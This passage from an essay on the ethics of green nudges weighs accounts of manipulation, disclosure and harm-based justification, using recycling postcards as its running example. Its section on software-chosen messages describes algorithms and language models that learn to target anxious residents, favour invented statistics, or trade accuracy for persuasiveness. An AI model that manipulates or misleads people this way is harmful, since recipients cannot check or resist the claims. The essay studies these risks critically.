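The philosopher Robert Noggle instead looks at the state of mind an influence is meant to produce. On his trickery account, manipulating people means trying to give them a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This explains why the same tactic can be fine in one case and manipulative in another. In Noggle's view, it isn't manipulative to make someone more afraid of a danger they have underestimated, but it would be to scare them about something harmless.

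Sunstein gives the example of a girl who cries because her mother won't come to the school play. If the tears are real, the mother learns how much the play matters to her daughter, which she ought to consider. If the girl is faking, she is manipulating her mother. Guilt about recycling is similar. A plastic bag can jam a sorting machine, so a twinge of guilt is reasonable, but it isn't reasonable to feel like a bad parent because of one bag.

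Nagging doesn't fit the trickery account well, because it needn't leave anyone with a false belief. Noggle later extended the account to cover pressure. He argues that manipulative pressure works only when people give in against their own better judgement, for instance by abandoning something important to stop a friend from sulking. If he is right, trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake.

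Sunstein is wary of Noggle's idea that manipulation leads people into mistakes, because manipulators can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a city knows that a resident believes whatever a certain footballer says, and pays him to tell her the correct recycling rule. She ends up with a true belief and recycles correctly, yet she might reasonably feel that the city had used her. Noggle could reply that her trust in the footballer's views on recycling is faulty, but the city didn't create that trust.

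The account also needs a standard for what counts as faulty. An official who sincerely repeats an exaggerated figure may be manipulating people if the standard is objective, but not if it is what the sender believes. Anne Barnhill similarly defines manipulation as making people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, and Sunstein prefers an objective standard for her definition.

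The self-interest condition gives an odd result for green nudges. Recycling mainly benefits other people, so making people feel excessively guilty about plastic bags would meet the condition more easily than making them feel excessively guilty about smoking, even if the tactic were identical. Sunstein's simpler reason for rejecting the condition is that people can be manipulated for their own good.

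### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The best example in *Online Manipulation* (2019) is a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Such an advert could be accurate and clearly labelled, but the teenager still couldn't see why it had arrived at that moment. An account of manipulation that examines only the content of a message would miss this.

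Some manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. Sunstein's grandmother once urged his mother to visit by saying, "We'll probably die soon." His mother saw what she was doing and felt manipulated anyway. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the grandmother's intention was plain too. Hidden influence is therefore better understood as one kind of manipulation than as a definition of it.

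### Carelessness and disrespect

The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, which covers both obvious and hidden cases. The manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method reveals to people the reasons they have. By this definition, the grandmother who wanted a visit and the advertisers who wanted sales didn't have to hide anything or intend any harm to be manipulative. This makes the account attractive for judging organisations that test a hundred slogans and use whichever sells best.

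Klenk's account gives a strange result when a careless sender happens to choose an honest message. Suppose a city sends residents accurate photographs of their plastic bags only because photographs did best in a trial, and would have sent lies if lies had done better. On this account, the photographs are manipulative, although residents get exactly what a scrupulous city would have sent. It seems more natural to criticise the city's attitude, which could lead to a worse message next time, than to call this message manipulative.

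Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation. For law and policy, he suggests defining it as influence, other than lying or deception, that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He adds that manipulation comes in degrees. He admits that the definition is a bit too broad, because talking down to people is disrespectful but not necessarily manipulative. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as respect, so his examples are more useful.

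Sunstein considers it at least mildly manipulative to warn people that a risk will triple when it will only rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Officials might also tell households that they will lose $1,000 a year if they don't save energy, which usually has more effect than saying they will gain $1,000 if they do. Sunstein thinks this is probably not manipulative, because people can still assess the overall effect.

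What the messages disclose explains the different verdicts better than the wording alone, since officials choose the more alarming wording in both cases. The energy message gives the full amount, while the warning leaves out the starting risk, which many readers would want to know. This suggests testing an environmental message by asking whether adding a missing fact would make it much less persuasive. A claim that postcards "cut contamination by 20%" could fail this test if contamination had only fallen from 2% to 1.6%.

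### Whether nudges give reasons

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that a default or a prominently placed option often works as an implicit recommendation, and that following recommendations is usually rational. He therefore rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. People may follow a recommendation without conscious thought, but an automatic process can still respond to good reasons.

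One of Levy's examples is a study in which lung specialists read about a patient. Of those deciding from scratch, 54% ordered a scan. When the description said another doctor had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

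His argument works well for a true descriptive norm. Suppose a new resident thinks the local plant is equally likely to accept or refuse plastic bags. She also assumes that 88% of carts are free of bags in places that refuse them, but only 40% in places that accept them. After seeing one neighbour's cart without a bag, she should think the probability that the plant refuses bags is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.40), or 69%. After five such carts, it should be 98%. An accurate statistic for the whole route would give her even stronger evidence, so following the crowd would be reasonable.

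If the city invents the statistic, the resident still reasons in the same way and reaches the same conclusion, which is correct if the plant does refuse bags. The city has given her a false premise without bypassing her reasoning. Levy accepts that nudges which present bad reasons undermine autonomy, just as lies and bad arguments do. His defence therefore depends on whether the message is true, and it doesn't cover an invented norm, even though invented and true norms work through the same psychology.

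People may not respond to norms only as evidence. In the original hotel experiment, guests reused their towels most when the sign cited previous guests in the same room, who had no special knowledge about towels. That looks more like conformity than reasoning, although the result did not replicate well. A better test would be to tell households the true figures for their own streets and check whether they respond more to 95% than to 55%. If both figures had the same effect, it would be hard to argue that people were weighing the evidence.

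Giving people accurate information about what others do can respect their reasoning and still be bad for the environment. When light electricity users in San Marcos learned that their neighbours used more, they seemed to increase their own use. On Levy's view, this could be a sensible response to learning that they had been unusually frugal.

Levy makes a narrower case for "nudges to reason", which *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes as changing minds by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. A photograph of a resident's own plastic bag could qualify, because it draws attention to a relevant fact. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replies to a critic that, at most, certain uses of these nudges may threaten autonomy, which he doesn't find particularly concerning.

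Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but objects that a designer who knows how they reason can rely on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. The designer can do this without lying, just by choosing which truths to show them.

### Five messages about one cart

Suppose a household put out a plastic bag last week, for the first time in eight weeks. On its route, 12% of carts contain a bag in any given week, which works out at about one bag per household every eight weeks. This household is therefore about average. The city could send it any of these messages:

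1. **Photograph.** A picture of the bag, with the words "The plant can't sort plastic bags. Please put your recycling in loose."
2. **Comparison.** "Last week, 88% of the carts on your route had no plastic bags. Yours did."
3. **Guilt.** "What will your children think of the world you left them?"
4. **Invented statistic.** "97% of your neighbours never use plastic bags."
5. **Timing.** The same photograph and words as the first message, sent to the resident's phone on an evening when software judges from their phone use that they are anxious, because anxious people comply more.

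The five accounts of manipulation would judge them roughly as follows.

| Message | Reduced control (Hausman and Welch) | Faulty belief or feeling (Noggle) | Hidden exploitation | Carelessness (Klenk) | Disrespect for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | No | No | No | No, if the city chose it to explain the rule | No |
| Comparison | Partly | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the city chose it only for its effect | Slightly |
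| Guilt | Probably | Yes, if one bag doesn't deserve that much guilt | No | Probably | Probably |
| Invented statistic | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trust counts as a vulnerability | Yes | No, because it is a lie |
| Timing | Yes | Only if anxiety distorts the resident's judgement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison is true, but it makes an average household look unusually bad. Noggle would object to the false impression if the city meant to create it. Sunstein says that truthful information about social norms isn't manipulative, but his objection to the tripled risk applies here, because the city has left out a fact that would change how the resident reads the figure. It could fix this by adding, "This was your first bag in eight weeks." That might make the card less effective, which is a good sign that the missing fact mattered.

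The guilt message shows why hidden influence can't be the only test of manipulation, since the resident can see what the city is doing and may resent it for that reason. Whether the message manipulates depends mostly on proportion. A card saying that bags jam the machines, and that someone has to clear them, might also cause some guilt, but it would explain why. East Lansing's emotional postcard, which was associated with a larger fall in contamination than the purely educational one, asked residents to think about the future of their waste. This was much milder than mentioning their children, and the card also showed them what to correct.

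Sunstein's definition of manipulation excludes only two of these messages, the photograph and the invented statistic. It excludes the statistic because he treats lying as a separate wrong, not because he thinks lying is better than manipulation. A city should therefore check whether a message is false as well as whether it is manipulative.

The timed message is the hardest case because there is nothing wrong with its content. For Susser and colleagues, it is the clearest example of manipulation among the five, since the resident can't see why the message came that evening and the city is exploiting a weakness. On Noggle's account, the city has taken advantage of a faulty emotion if anxiety makes the resident think that one bag is a disaster, but there may be no mistake if it only makes them more likely to read the card. The hidden-influence account is more convincing here, because a resident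 who found out would probably object in either case. A reminder timed for the evening before collection doesn't raise this problem, because it arrives when it is useful and the city could happily explain the timing.

### When software chooses the message

Unlike a poster, a system that learns can change its message every time someone responds. Yeung (2016) coined the term "hypernudge" for this kind of nudging, which draws on large amounts of data and continuous updating. Her paper concerns software that guides people's decisions rather than making them. According to the abstract, this software finds correlations that people could not otherwise observe and uses them to steer attention and choices in the direction its designer prefers.

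Such a system could arrive at the timed message without anyone having thought of it. Suppose a bandit algorithm chooses when to send each card and is rewarded for every clean cart. It might learn that cards work best after an evening of restless phone use. Even if nothing in the program refers to anxiety, the resident gets the same message at the same moment as if an official had deliberately targeted their anxiety.

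Accounts that require an intention have trouble with this case. Hausman and Welch object to one agent imposing its will on another, and Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt. If neither the software nor its designers tried to exploit anxiety, nobody seems to have manipulated the resident. Klenk's account does better, because a city that rewards software only for compliance, without checking how the software gets it, is careless about people's reasons. In 2023, Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed another solution, which is to call an AI system manipulative if it acts as if it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. Their definition avoids having to settle whether the system really has intentions.

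Engineers can test for this kind of "as if" intention by removing the phone data and checking whether the software still picks the same evenings. They could also compare anxious and calm evenings that are equally close to collection day. If the software keeps choosing the anxious ones, convenience can't explain the choice. Neither test would show what the designers intended, but the city would know enough to switch off that use of the data.

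Recipients are also less able to catch a bad message if everyone gets a different one. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking a claim. If a city prints the same false statistic on cards to 7,000 households, the chance that at least one of them checks it is 99.9%. If a language model makes up a statistic for a single household, the chance is 0.1%. If the model makes up a different statistic for each of the 7,000 households, someone will probably still catch one, but that won't show whether the others were false.

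A Facebook experiment described by Sunstein illustrates how hard it is for users to tell that their feed has been altered. In 2012, the company changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Users' own posts shifted in the same direction. A user who saw fewer positive posts had no unaltered feed for comparison, and might have concluded that their friends were having a bad time.

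Software can also search for flattering or unflattering truths much faster than a person can. Suppose each street has 20 households, and each household has a 12% chance of putting out a plastic bag in any week. The chance that a particular street has no bags in a given week is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. With one street and eight weeks to choose from, the chance of finding at least one week without bags is 48%. With five streets, it is 96%. The software could therefore almost always tell a household, truthfully, that a nearby street had recently gone a week without a plastic bag, although that street might be no better than any other. Checking each sentence for truth wouldn't catch this. The city would have to choose the street and the period before looking at the results.

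### Persuasiveness and accuracy

A system rewarded only for compliance will favour whichever message produces the most compliance, whether or not it is true. If a true card produces 60 clean carts out of 100 and an invented statistic produces 64, a bandit algorithm will gradually send the invented one to almost everybody. Subtracting points for false claims helps only if the penalty is large enough. A penalty equal to three clean carts per 100 would still leave the invented statistic ahead by one. Excluding false messages before the algorithm can choose them would be safer.

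Language models make this harder because they keep writing new claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, to check 466,769 claims that models made while trying to change British adults' political opinions. It rated 81% of the claims more accurate than not, but many of the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

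The experiment closest to a nudging system trained on results used a reward model, which is software trained in this case on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Nobody had told the system to mislead people. The loss of accuracy was small, but it came from the kind of indifference that Klenk describes.

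Instructions had a larger effect. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the claims made by OpenAI's GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. With GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. This happened even though the instruction asked for high-quality facts, so asking a model for good evidence does not ensure that its claims are accurate.

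The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive settings:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A person in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of claims, and the rest from the higher error rate.

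Falsehoods may be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training a model to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear change in persuasion. These results suggest that a city could insist on accuracy without losing much effect. But the instruction to make things up changed the model's accuracy so little that it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

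Facts also worked better than more psychological methods. Appeals to a person's moral values, and conversations modelled on sympathetic doorstep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. Tailoring added only 0.4 points on average. The main danger in these conversations was therefore that people reasoned from a long list of claims, some of them false, which they had no time to check, rather than that the AI found a personal weakness and got around their reasoning.

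The problem should be smaller and easier to control in recycling messages, because a postcard has room for only one or two claims. A city can check "your cart contained a plastic bag" against the photograph, and take any statistic from its records instead of letting the model write one. Energy advice is harder to check because it often includes an estimate of future savings.

Automatic checking would be cheaper than having a person read every message, but it can become less effective when software selects messages for compliance. Suppose that 20% of a model's drafts contain a false claim, and that a checker catches 90% of those and rejects no true drafts. Out of 100 drafts, 80 true ones and 2 false ones get through, so a message picked at random from these would be false about 2% of the time. If software trained on compliance is three times as likely to pick any given false draft as any given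 true one, the figure rises to about 7%. A city that tests its checker on ordinary drafts would therefore underestimate how many false messages residents get, so it should test the messages it sends.

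## Whether environmental benefit justifies nudging

An honest message may not be worth sending if it annoys people and achieves nothing. Whether a message manipulates therefore doesn't settle whether it is permissible all things considered, which depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it burdens the people who receive it.

### Preventing harm to others

Many critics object to nudges as paternalistic, arguing that a government shouldn't interfere with adults merely for their own good. A postcard asking residents to keep plastic bags out of their recycling avoids this objection because it mainly protects other people, such as the workers who clear jammed sorting machines and the residents who pay for spoiled loads. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a state may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others, so even compulsion can be permissible in such cases. DesRoches,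 Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *When is green nudging ethically permissible?*, conclude that green nudges are easier to justify than nudges for a person's own good, other things being equal.

But this argument answers only the objection that nudging is paternalistic. Hausman and Welch's subliminal television message would bypass viewers' judgement just as much if it told them to recycle as if it told them to brush their teeth. A city's power to fine people for contamination also doesn't entitle it to nudge them in any way it likes. A fine costs residents more than a postcard does, but they can see it, weigh it and contest it.

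Siipi and Koi (2021), in *The Ethics of Climate Nudges*, point out that a climate nudge benefits everyone, including the person nudged, but may burden that person more than it helps them, so its justification has to come from the good it does for others. This justification has had little scrutiny, since only three of the 129 papers on the ethics of nudging that they analysed discussed climate action.

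### The Pro Tanto Model

DesRoches and colleagues first consider a rule that nobody may harm anybody, which would allow a green nudge only if it left no one worse off. They reject the rule because it would forbid a nudge that slightly inconvenienced a few people, even if it averted a catastrophe.

Their Pro Tanto Model weighs harms instead. A pro tanto reason is one that counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed. When an activity harms other people, the government has a pro tanto reason to discourage it, provided the harm is more than negligible and more than a bare possibility. A green nudge is then permissible if and only if it meets three conditions:

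1. It works.
2. It is cost-effective.
3. The harm it prevents is not outweighed by the harm it does, which usually falls on the people nudged. Disrespect and violations of autonomy count as harms, along with inconvenience.

The verdict comes in degrees, which depend on how serious the prevented harm is.

| Effect on the people nudged | Prevents ordinary harm | Prevents catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
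| None, or they benefit | Fully permissible | Fully permissible |
| Slightly worse off | Permissible but objectionable | Permissible, with a minor objection |
| Much worse off | Impermissible | Permissible but objectionable |

To meet the first condition, a recycling postcard has to reduce environmental harm, and changing behaviour doesn't always do that. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, discuss a Swiss trial in which over 85% of individuals stayed for years on a default green electricity tariff. They argue that the tariff mostly reallocated existing green electricity, so it had little effect on emissions. Wilson, Delmas and Rajagopal (2025), in *Behavioral interventions for waste reduction*, describe a leaflet that told shoppers to check use-by dates. If shoppers then choose only the freshest food, the shop may throw away what they leave behind. San José's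 tags did reduce contamination, at least for a week or two, and East Lansing's postcards probably did too.

Showing that a nudge is cost-effective is harder than it sounds. Suppose each household recycles 200 kg a year and postcards cut contamination from 14% to 12%, keeping 4 kg of rubbish per household out of the recycling. If a year of the programme cost $2.80 per household, as the East Lansing project did, the city would pay $700 for each tonne kept out. To show that the postcards were worth the money, it would have to count jammed machines and spoiled paper as well as the cost of landfilling the rubbish.

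A postcard that only shows the bag and explains the rule easily meets the third condition, because it causes the recipient a moment's embarrassment at most. An honest postcard is therefore permissible under the model if it is good value.

The model is less helpful with the invented statistic from the earlier example, which produced 64 clean carts out of 100. It counts disrespect against a nudge but doesn't set the number of clean carts that would outweigh a lie. A true card produced 60, so the lie added only four. Comparing a nudge with the least objectionable alternative, instead of with doing nothing, rules out many dubious messages that the model might otherwise allow.

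The economist Christian Schubert's earlier framework, as DesRoches and colleagues summarise it, requires green nudges to respect autonomy, leave people able to set their own rules, and be fair. DesRoches and colleagues object that it doesn't explain how to weigh these requirements against preventing harm, especially catastrophic harm. They are right that small intrusions, such as an unwanted reminder, require some weighing. But a fixed rule against false statements is safer, because a city that allows itself to lie for good causes can usually find a cause to justify a lie.

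The column for catastrophic harm can also be misused. Climate change may be catastrophic, but a letter that cuts a household's electricity use by 1 or 2% doesn't prevent a catastrophe. The model should therefore classify a nudge by the harm it prevents, not by the size of the problem it addresses. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that green nudges could even be obligatory, but only as part of the most cost-effective set of policies for making catastrophe less likely.

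Siipi and Koi also favour weighing, but they want officials to consider more than harm and cost, and to justify overriding any consideration. One of their concerns is whether officials know which behaviour is best. Experts often know more than residents about emissions, but the effects of new products can be uncertain. In recycling, the correct behaviour can change with the local plant's rules, as it did when Central Okanagan decided to accept flexible plastics.

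### Small benefits and repeated intrusions

One objection to environmental nudges is that they intrude on people for too small a benefit, since one household's plastic bag does very little damage and the climate would be no different if one person stopped driving. DesRoches and colleagues reply that this objection would count against every environmental policy, because the harm comes from what many people do together. They add that a nudge aimed at everyone doesn't single anyone out.

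The second reply fails for tailored nudges, because a photograph of a resident's own rubbish does single that resident out. The first is better, but intrusions add up just as benefits do. Suppose a reminder prevents 5 cents' worth of environmental damage and causes 10 cents' worth of annoyance. Sending it to a million people would prevent $50,000 of damage and cause $100,000 of annoyance. A large total benefit therefore can't justify a message that causes even more harm in total.

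Algorithmic systems make this problem worse because each extra message costs almost nothing to send. A city might be able to justify each of its reminders about bags, heating and showers, and still end up pestering people every day. DesRoches and colleagues would ignore negligible harms, which helps. Limiting the total number of messages per household would help more, and would make the city choose the most important ones.

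### What recipients would pay

In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) measured what home energy reports are worth to the people who get them. The experiment covered 19,929 households that bought gas from a utility in New York State. Opower sent up to four reports to a random half of them during the winter of 2014–15, then surveyed the recipients.

In the survey, recipients chose between cheques of various sizes, with or without another year of reports. Someone who prefers four more reports and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque alone values the reports at $1 or more. Someone who accepts a smaller cheque to stop the reports gives them a negative value. The choices had real consequences because the utility picked one question by lottery and sent each household what it had chosen.

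On average, households would pay about $2.80 for a second year of home energy reports, according to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*. One in five would pay at least $9, but 34% didn't want the reports even for free. The average is partly an extrapolation, since only about a quarter of households answered.

Yet only 16 of the roughly 10,000 recipients had opted out before the second year, according to Allcott and Kessler's 2016 draft of *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*. This weakens the usual defence that people can easily avoid a nudge they dislike. Recipients probably thought cancelling was too much trouble when they could just throw the letter away. A city therefore shouldn't take a low opt-out rate as evidence that people approve.

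The reports saved people money on gas, but using less gas took effort, expense or a colder house, and some people disliked being compared with their neighbours. The researchers estimated these costs from the gap between what households saved on their bills and what they would pay for the reports. J-PAL puts that gap at about $2.10. After counting the costs, another year of reports produced a net social benefit of $0.77 per household. Ignoring them would have given about $2.87, almost four times as much. Across all such programmes up to January 2017, ignoring these costs could overstate the benefits by $620 million.

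Guilt seems to have been a smaller part of the cost than critics might expect. In the phone survey, 63% of respondents said the reports made them feel neither proud nor guilty, and positive feelings were more common than negative ones. Heavy users were more likely to feel guilty or pressured. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the value they put on the reports by $0.69. But when asked directly, 49% said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said they would like them more. Perhaps people find the comparison both interesting and uncomfortable.

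The economist Edward Glaeser has argued that many nudges work like emotional taxes in that they make people feel worse, but they raise no revenue. If a charge and a guilt-inducing letter change behaviour equally, the charge also gives the city money to spend or return to residents. This is a good reason to prefer a message that explains the rule over one that works only by making people feel bad.

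Software could also reduce the downsides of nudging by choosing recipients differently. Allcott and Kessler developed an algorithm that selects the households where reports would produce the largest net benefit, and estimate that it would double the total gain. Net benefit is a better goal for targeting than change in behaviour, since some people may change a lot but hate doing so.

Recycling postcards may do worse on this measure than energy reports, because sorting waste correctly rarely saves the household any money. East Lansing asked residents whether the postcards were helpful, but a city could learn more by asking them to choose between a small discount on their waste bill with another year of postcards and one without. Even then, their answers couldn't settle every moral question, because residents who never discover that a statistic was invented won't demand compensation for it.

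### Who bears the burden

An average can hide an unfair distribution. Siipi and Koi cite the legal scholar Jessica Roberts, who calls people "nudge-proof" when they can't do what a nudge encourages. For example, encouragement to exercise is useless to a parent with no childcare and no safe place to run. Similarly, a resident with no room for a second bin, or a large family whose rubbish bin is always full, may already understand the recycling rules. Sending them more postcards would make them feel guiltier but wouldn't solve their lack of space.

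Other nudges affect disadvantaged people too strongly. Roberts's example is a default green tariff that costs more than the ordinary one. Poorer customers are more likely to stay on the default, and the higher price hurts them most. Siipi and Koi suggest that combining the default with a lower price may be fairer. They also note that people under stress may be less likely to notice a nudge, and so less able to resist it.

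The Pro Tanto Model could take fairness into account by giving more weight to burdens on poorer people, but the three conditions do not require this. A city should therefore check separately who gets the messages, who manages to comply and how much of a burden compliance places on them. Carbon footprints depend mainly on people's socioeconomic status, according to research that Siipi and Koi cite, so a climate programme that places the heaviest burden on poor households would be hard to defend.

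If a household still puts rubbish in its recycling after two postcards, the next message could offer a larger rubbish bin or a phone call. This would be fairer than more persuasion and might also work better, since free bins increased recycling in the Peruvian trial after persuasive messages had failed.

### Disagreement about the aim

Some people reject climate science, and others accept it but oppose action to limit warming. Siipi and Koi argue that a nudge should match the values of most of the people it reaches, and that dissenters can protect themselves by choosing another option. But dissenters can do this only if they know what the nudge is for. For example, a driver might welcome encouragement to cycle as health advice but resent it if they knew it was climate policy.

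Being open about the aim can therefore make a climate nudge less effective among the people who object to it. Siipi and Koi think the seriousness of climate change might sometimes justify leaving the aim unclear. This is the weakest part of their argument, because if dissenters are protected only by their freedom to choose otherwise, hiding the information they need to use that freedom removes the protection. They also suggest working with willing people and letting new norms spread, which is a better option. They cite models in which a committed minority of 25% can change what the majority does.

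Postcards about recycling can be justified with less public agreement than climate nudges. A resident who thinks climate change is a hoax can still accept that plastic bags jam recycling machines and raise the cost of a service everyone shares. Encouraging people to eat less meat depends on a much more contested judgement, so it needs a clearer public mandate.

DesRoches and colleagues leave open whether citizens should help decide which harms are negligible, ordinary or catastrophic, yet whoever classifies the harm largely determines what the model permits. The elected council is the obvious body to do this for a city programme. It can decide which harm to reduce and which techniques to forbid, and voters can remove its members. The company that supplies the cameras has no such authority, and it may profit from sending more messages. If the algorithm learned to optimise for a new goal, such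 as reducing the total amount people throw away, the council would need to approve the change, even if the goal were a good one.

### Nudges and structural policy

A nudge that meets all of these conditions can still be a mistake if it takes the place of something better. Chater and Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who have worked on nudges, now think their field has made this mistake. They distinguish the "i-frame", which looks for solutions in individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", which looks for them in rules, prices and institutions. For waste, their i-frame examples include painted footsteps leading to rubbish bins, while their s-frame examples are bans on plastic bags and policies that make polluters pay.

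Some critics argue that nudges do little and also weaken support for policies that would do more. In their view, companies have encouraged this by presenting pollution as a matter of individual responsibility. The oil company BP, for example, promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Such campaigns suggest that companies expect to benefit from this message, but they don't show how much it changes what voters want.

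The most direct evidence comes from six survey experiments that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. In the first, 70% of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity by default. In another experiment, where the tax was described as more costly, adding the green nudge reduced support from 45% to 26%. Adding a nudge about retirement savings had no effect, so participants were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Among graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59% when asked about the nudge first.

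These answers concern hypothetical policies, so they have the same weakness as surveys of people's intentions to recycle. The effect also varied, and in four of the comparisons it was small enough to be due to chance. But the experiments suggest a simple remedy. When the researchers explained that the green nudge would have only a small effect, support for the tax was 72%, compared with 60% without the explanation. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A city may therefore avoid much of the problem by reporting its results honestly instead of advertising a 2% saving as a solution to climate change.

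Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. Chater and Loewenstein cite a Japanese study in which households randomly assigned to report their own energy-saving actions became less supportive of a carbon tax. They also cite a meta-analysis by Alexander Maki and colleagues, in which acting for the environment slightly reduced people's support for environmental policy. This small average effect justifies caution, but it does not show that nudges generally prevent reform. One pro-environmental behaviour can also encourage others. Wilson and colleagues describe a study in which households given composting kits also took shorter showers and walked or cycled more.

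The two kinds of policy can also support each other. Chater and Loewenstein's example of success is smoking, which the United States reduced with taxes and indoor bans as well as warning labels. DesRoches and colleagues add that nudges might make an unpopular tax more acceptable. In recycling, a bag ban would remove much of the need for postcards about bags. A new charge for rubbish might tempt people to hide rubbish in the recycling, which would increase the need for postcards.

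Siipi and Koi also question whether citizens are the right target, since nearly two-thirds of carbon emissions can be traced to 90 industrial producers. A regulator would need to reach far fewer organisations than if it targeted millions of households. Household behaviour still matters, though, because much of the carbon comes from customers burning the fuel those companies sell.

### What researchers choose to test

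Research on nudges can also crowd out research on structural policy, because time and money are limited. Wilson and colleagues reviewed 99 experiments, published between 2017 and 2021, on reducing waste, including excessive use of energy and water. More than 80% of the studies targeted individuals or households, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Waste Reduction Gets a Lot of Study*.

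Of the experiments, 85% took place in real-world settings and 72% measured behaviour directly, but 38% of the interventions lasted a day or less and only 7% lasted more than a year. Nearly half of the studies concerned gas and electricity, and 31% concerned solid waste. Wilson and colleagues compare this focus on energy to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp. Energy use is easier to measure because utilities already have a meter on every home, whereas someone usually has to collect, sort and weigh household rubbish.

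Researchers also have a statistical reason to study households rather than whole towns. A study of ten towns has ten data points, but sampling 20 households in each gives 200, which makes it easier to get a statistically significant result and publish it. It is also much easier to vary the letters that households receive than the laws that apply to them.

This concentration shows that there is much more experimental evidence on persuading households than on changing the systems they depend on. Those systems matter because careful sorting achieves nothing if the local plant can't process the material separately. But the concentration doesn't prove that nudges have displaced better research. A third of the studies tested economic incentives, so a focus on households isn't always a focus on nudges. The review also covered only experiments in psychology, management and economics journals, so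 it would have missed a study that compared a country's waste before and after a bag ban.

Wilson and colleagues propose testing larger changes by introducing them in a random order, as Tacoma could do with its camera routes. A city could test camera feedback, charges based on how much rubbish people throw away, or both in this way. That would show whether a postcard adds anything once the price and the bins are right.

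## Consent, disclosure and the law

A city can tell residents that it hopes a message will change their behaviour, but officials may hesitate if they agree with the philosopher Luc Bovens that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". In 2011 a House of Lords committee said it preferred telling people about a nudge directly, but it accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller openness might make them less effective. Later experiments suggest that telling people about a nudge reduces its effect only slightly, although nearly all tested defaults and most took place online or in a laboratory.

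### Whether a warning spoils the effect

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to decide. For five treatments, such as dialysis, the form already had an answer ticked. These defaults favoured comfort for some participants, chosen at random, and a longer life for the others. The researchers warned some people about the defaults beforehand and told the rest only afterwards.

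| Share choosing comfort | Comfort already ticked | Longer life already ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |

The default's effect was about two-fifths smaller with a warning, but it did not disappear. The groups were small, so part of the difference could be chance. The warning also explained that other people had the opposite answers preselected, so nobody could take the default as advice. A city's disclosure would probably weaken a nudge less, because residents could still treat the message as a recommendation.

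If the researchers had tested only the comfort default, they might have concluded that the warning strengthened it, because comfort choices rose from 46.9% to 50.7%. But the warning raised comfort choices even more, by 11 points, among people given the opposite default. It may have made people think harder about a choice in which most already leaned towards comfort. To find out whether disclosure weakens a nudge, researchers need to compare the nudged group with people who got no nudge or the opposite one.

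Few later experiments have done this. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that people were more likely to follow a nudge if a message disclosed it. In the experiments that also had a group without a nudge, disclosure had no significant effect, but that analysis used far less data and can't rule out that disclosure makes nudges moderately less effective. An earlier review by Paunov (2021) counted 87 tests: 33 found that disclosure helped, 52 found no effect and two found that it did harm. This count is reassuring, although small experiments can easily miss a real effect.

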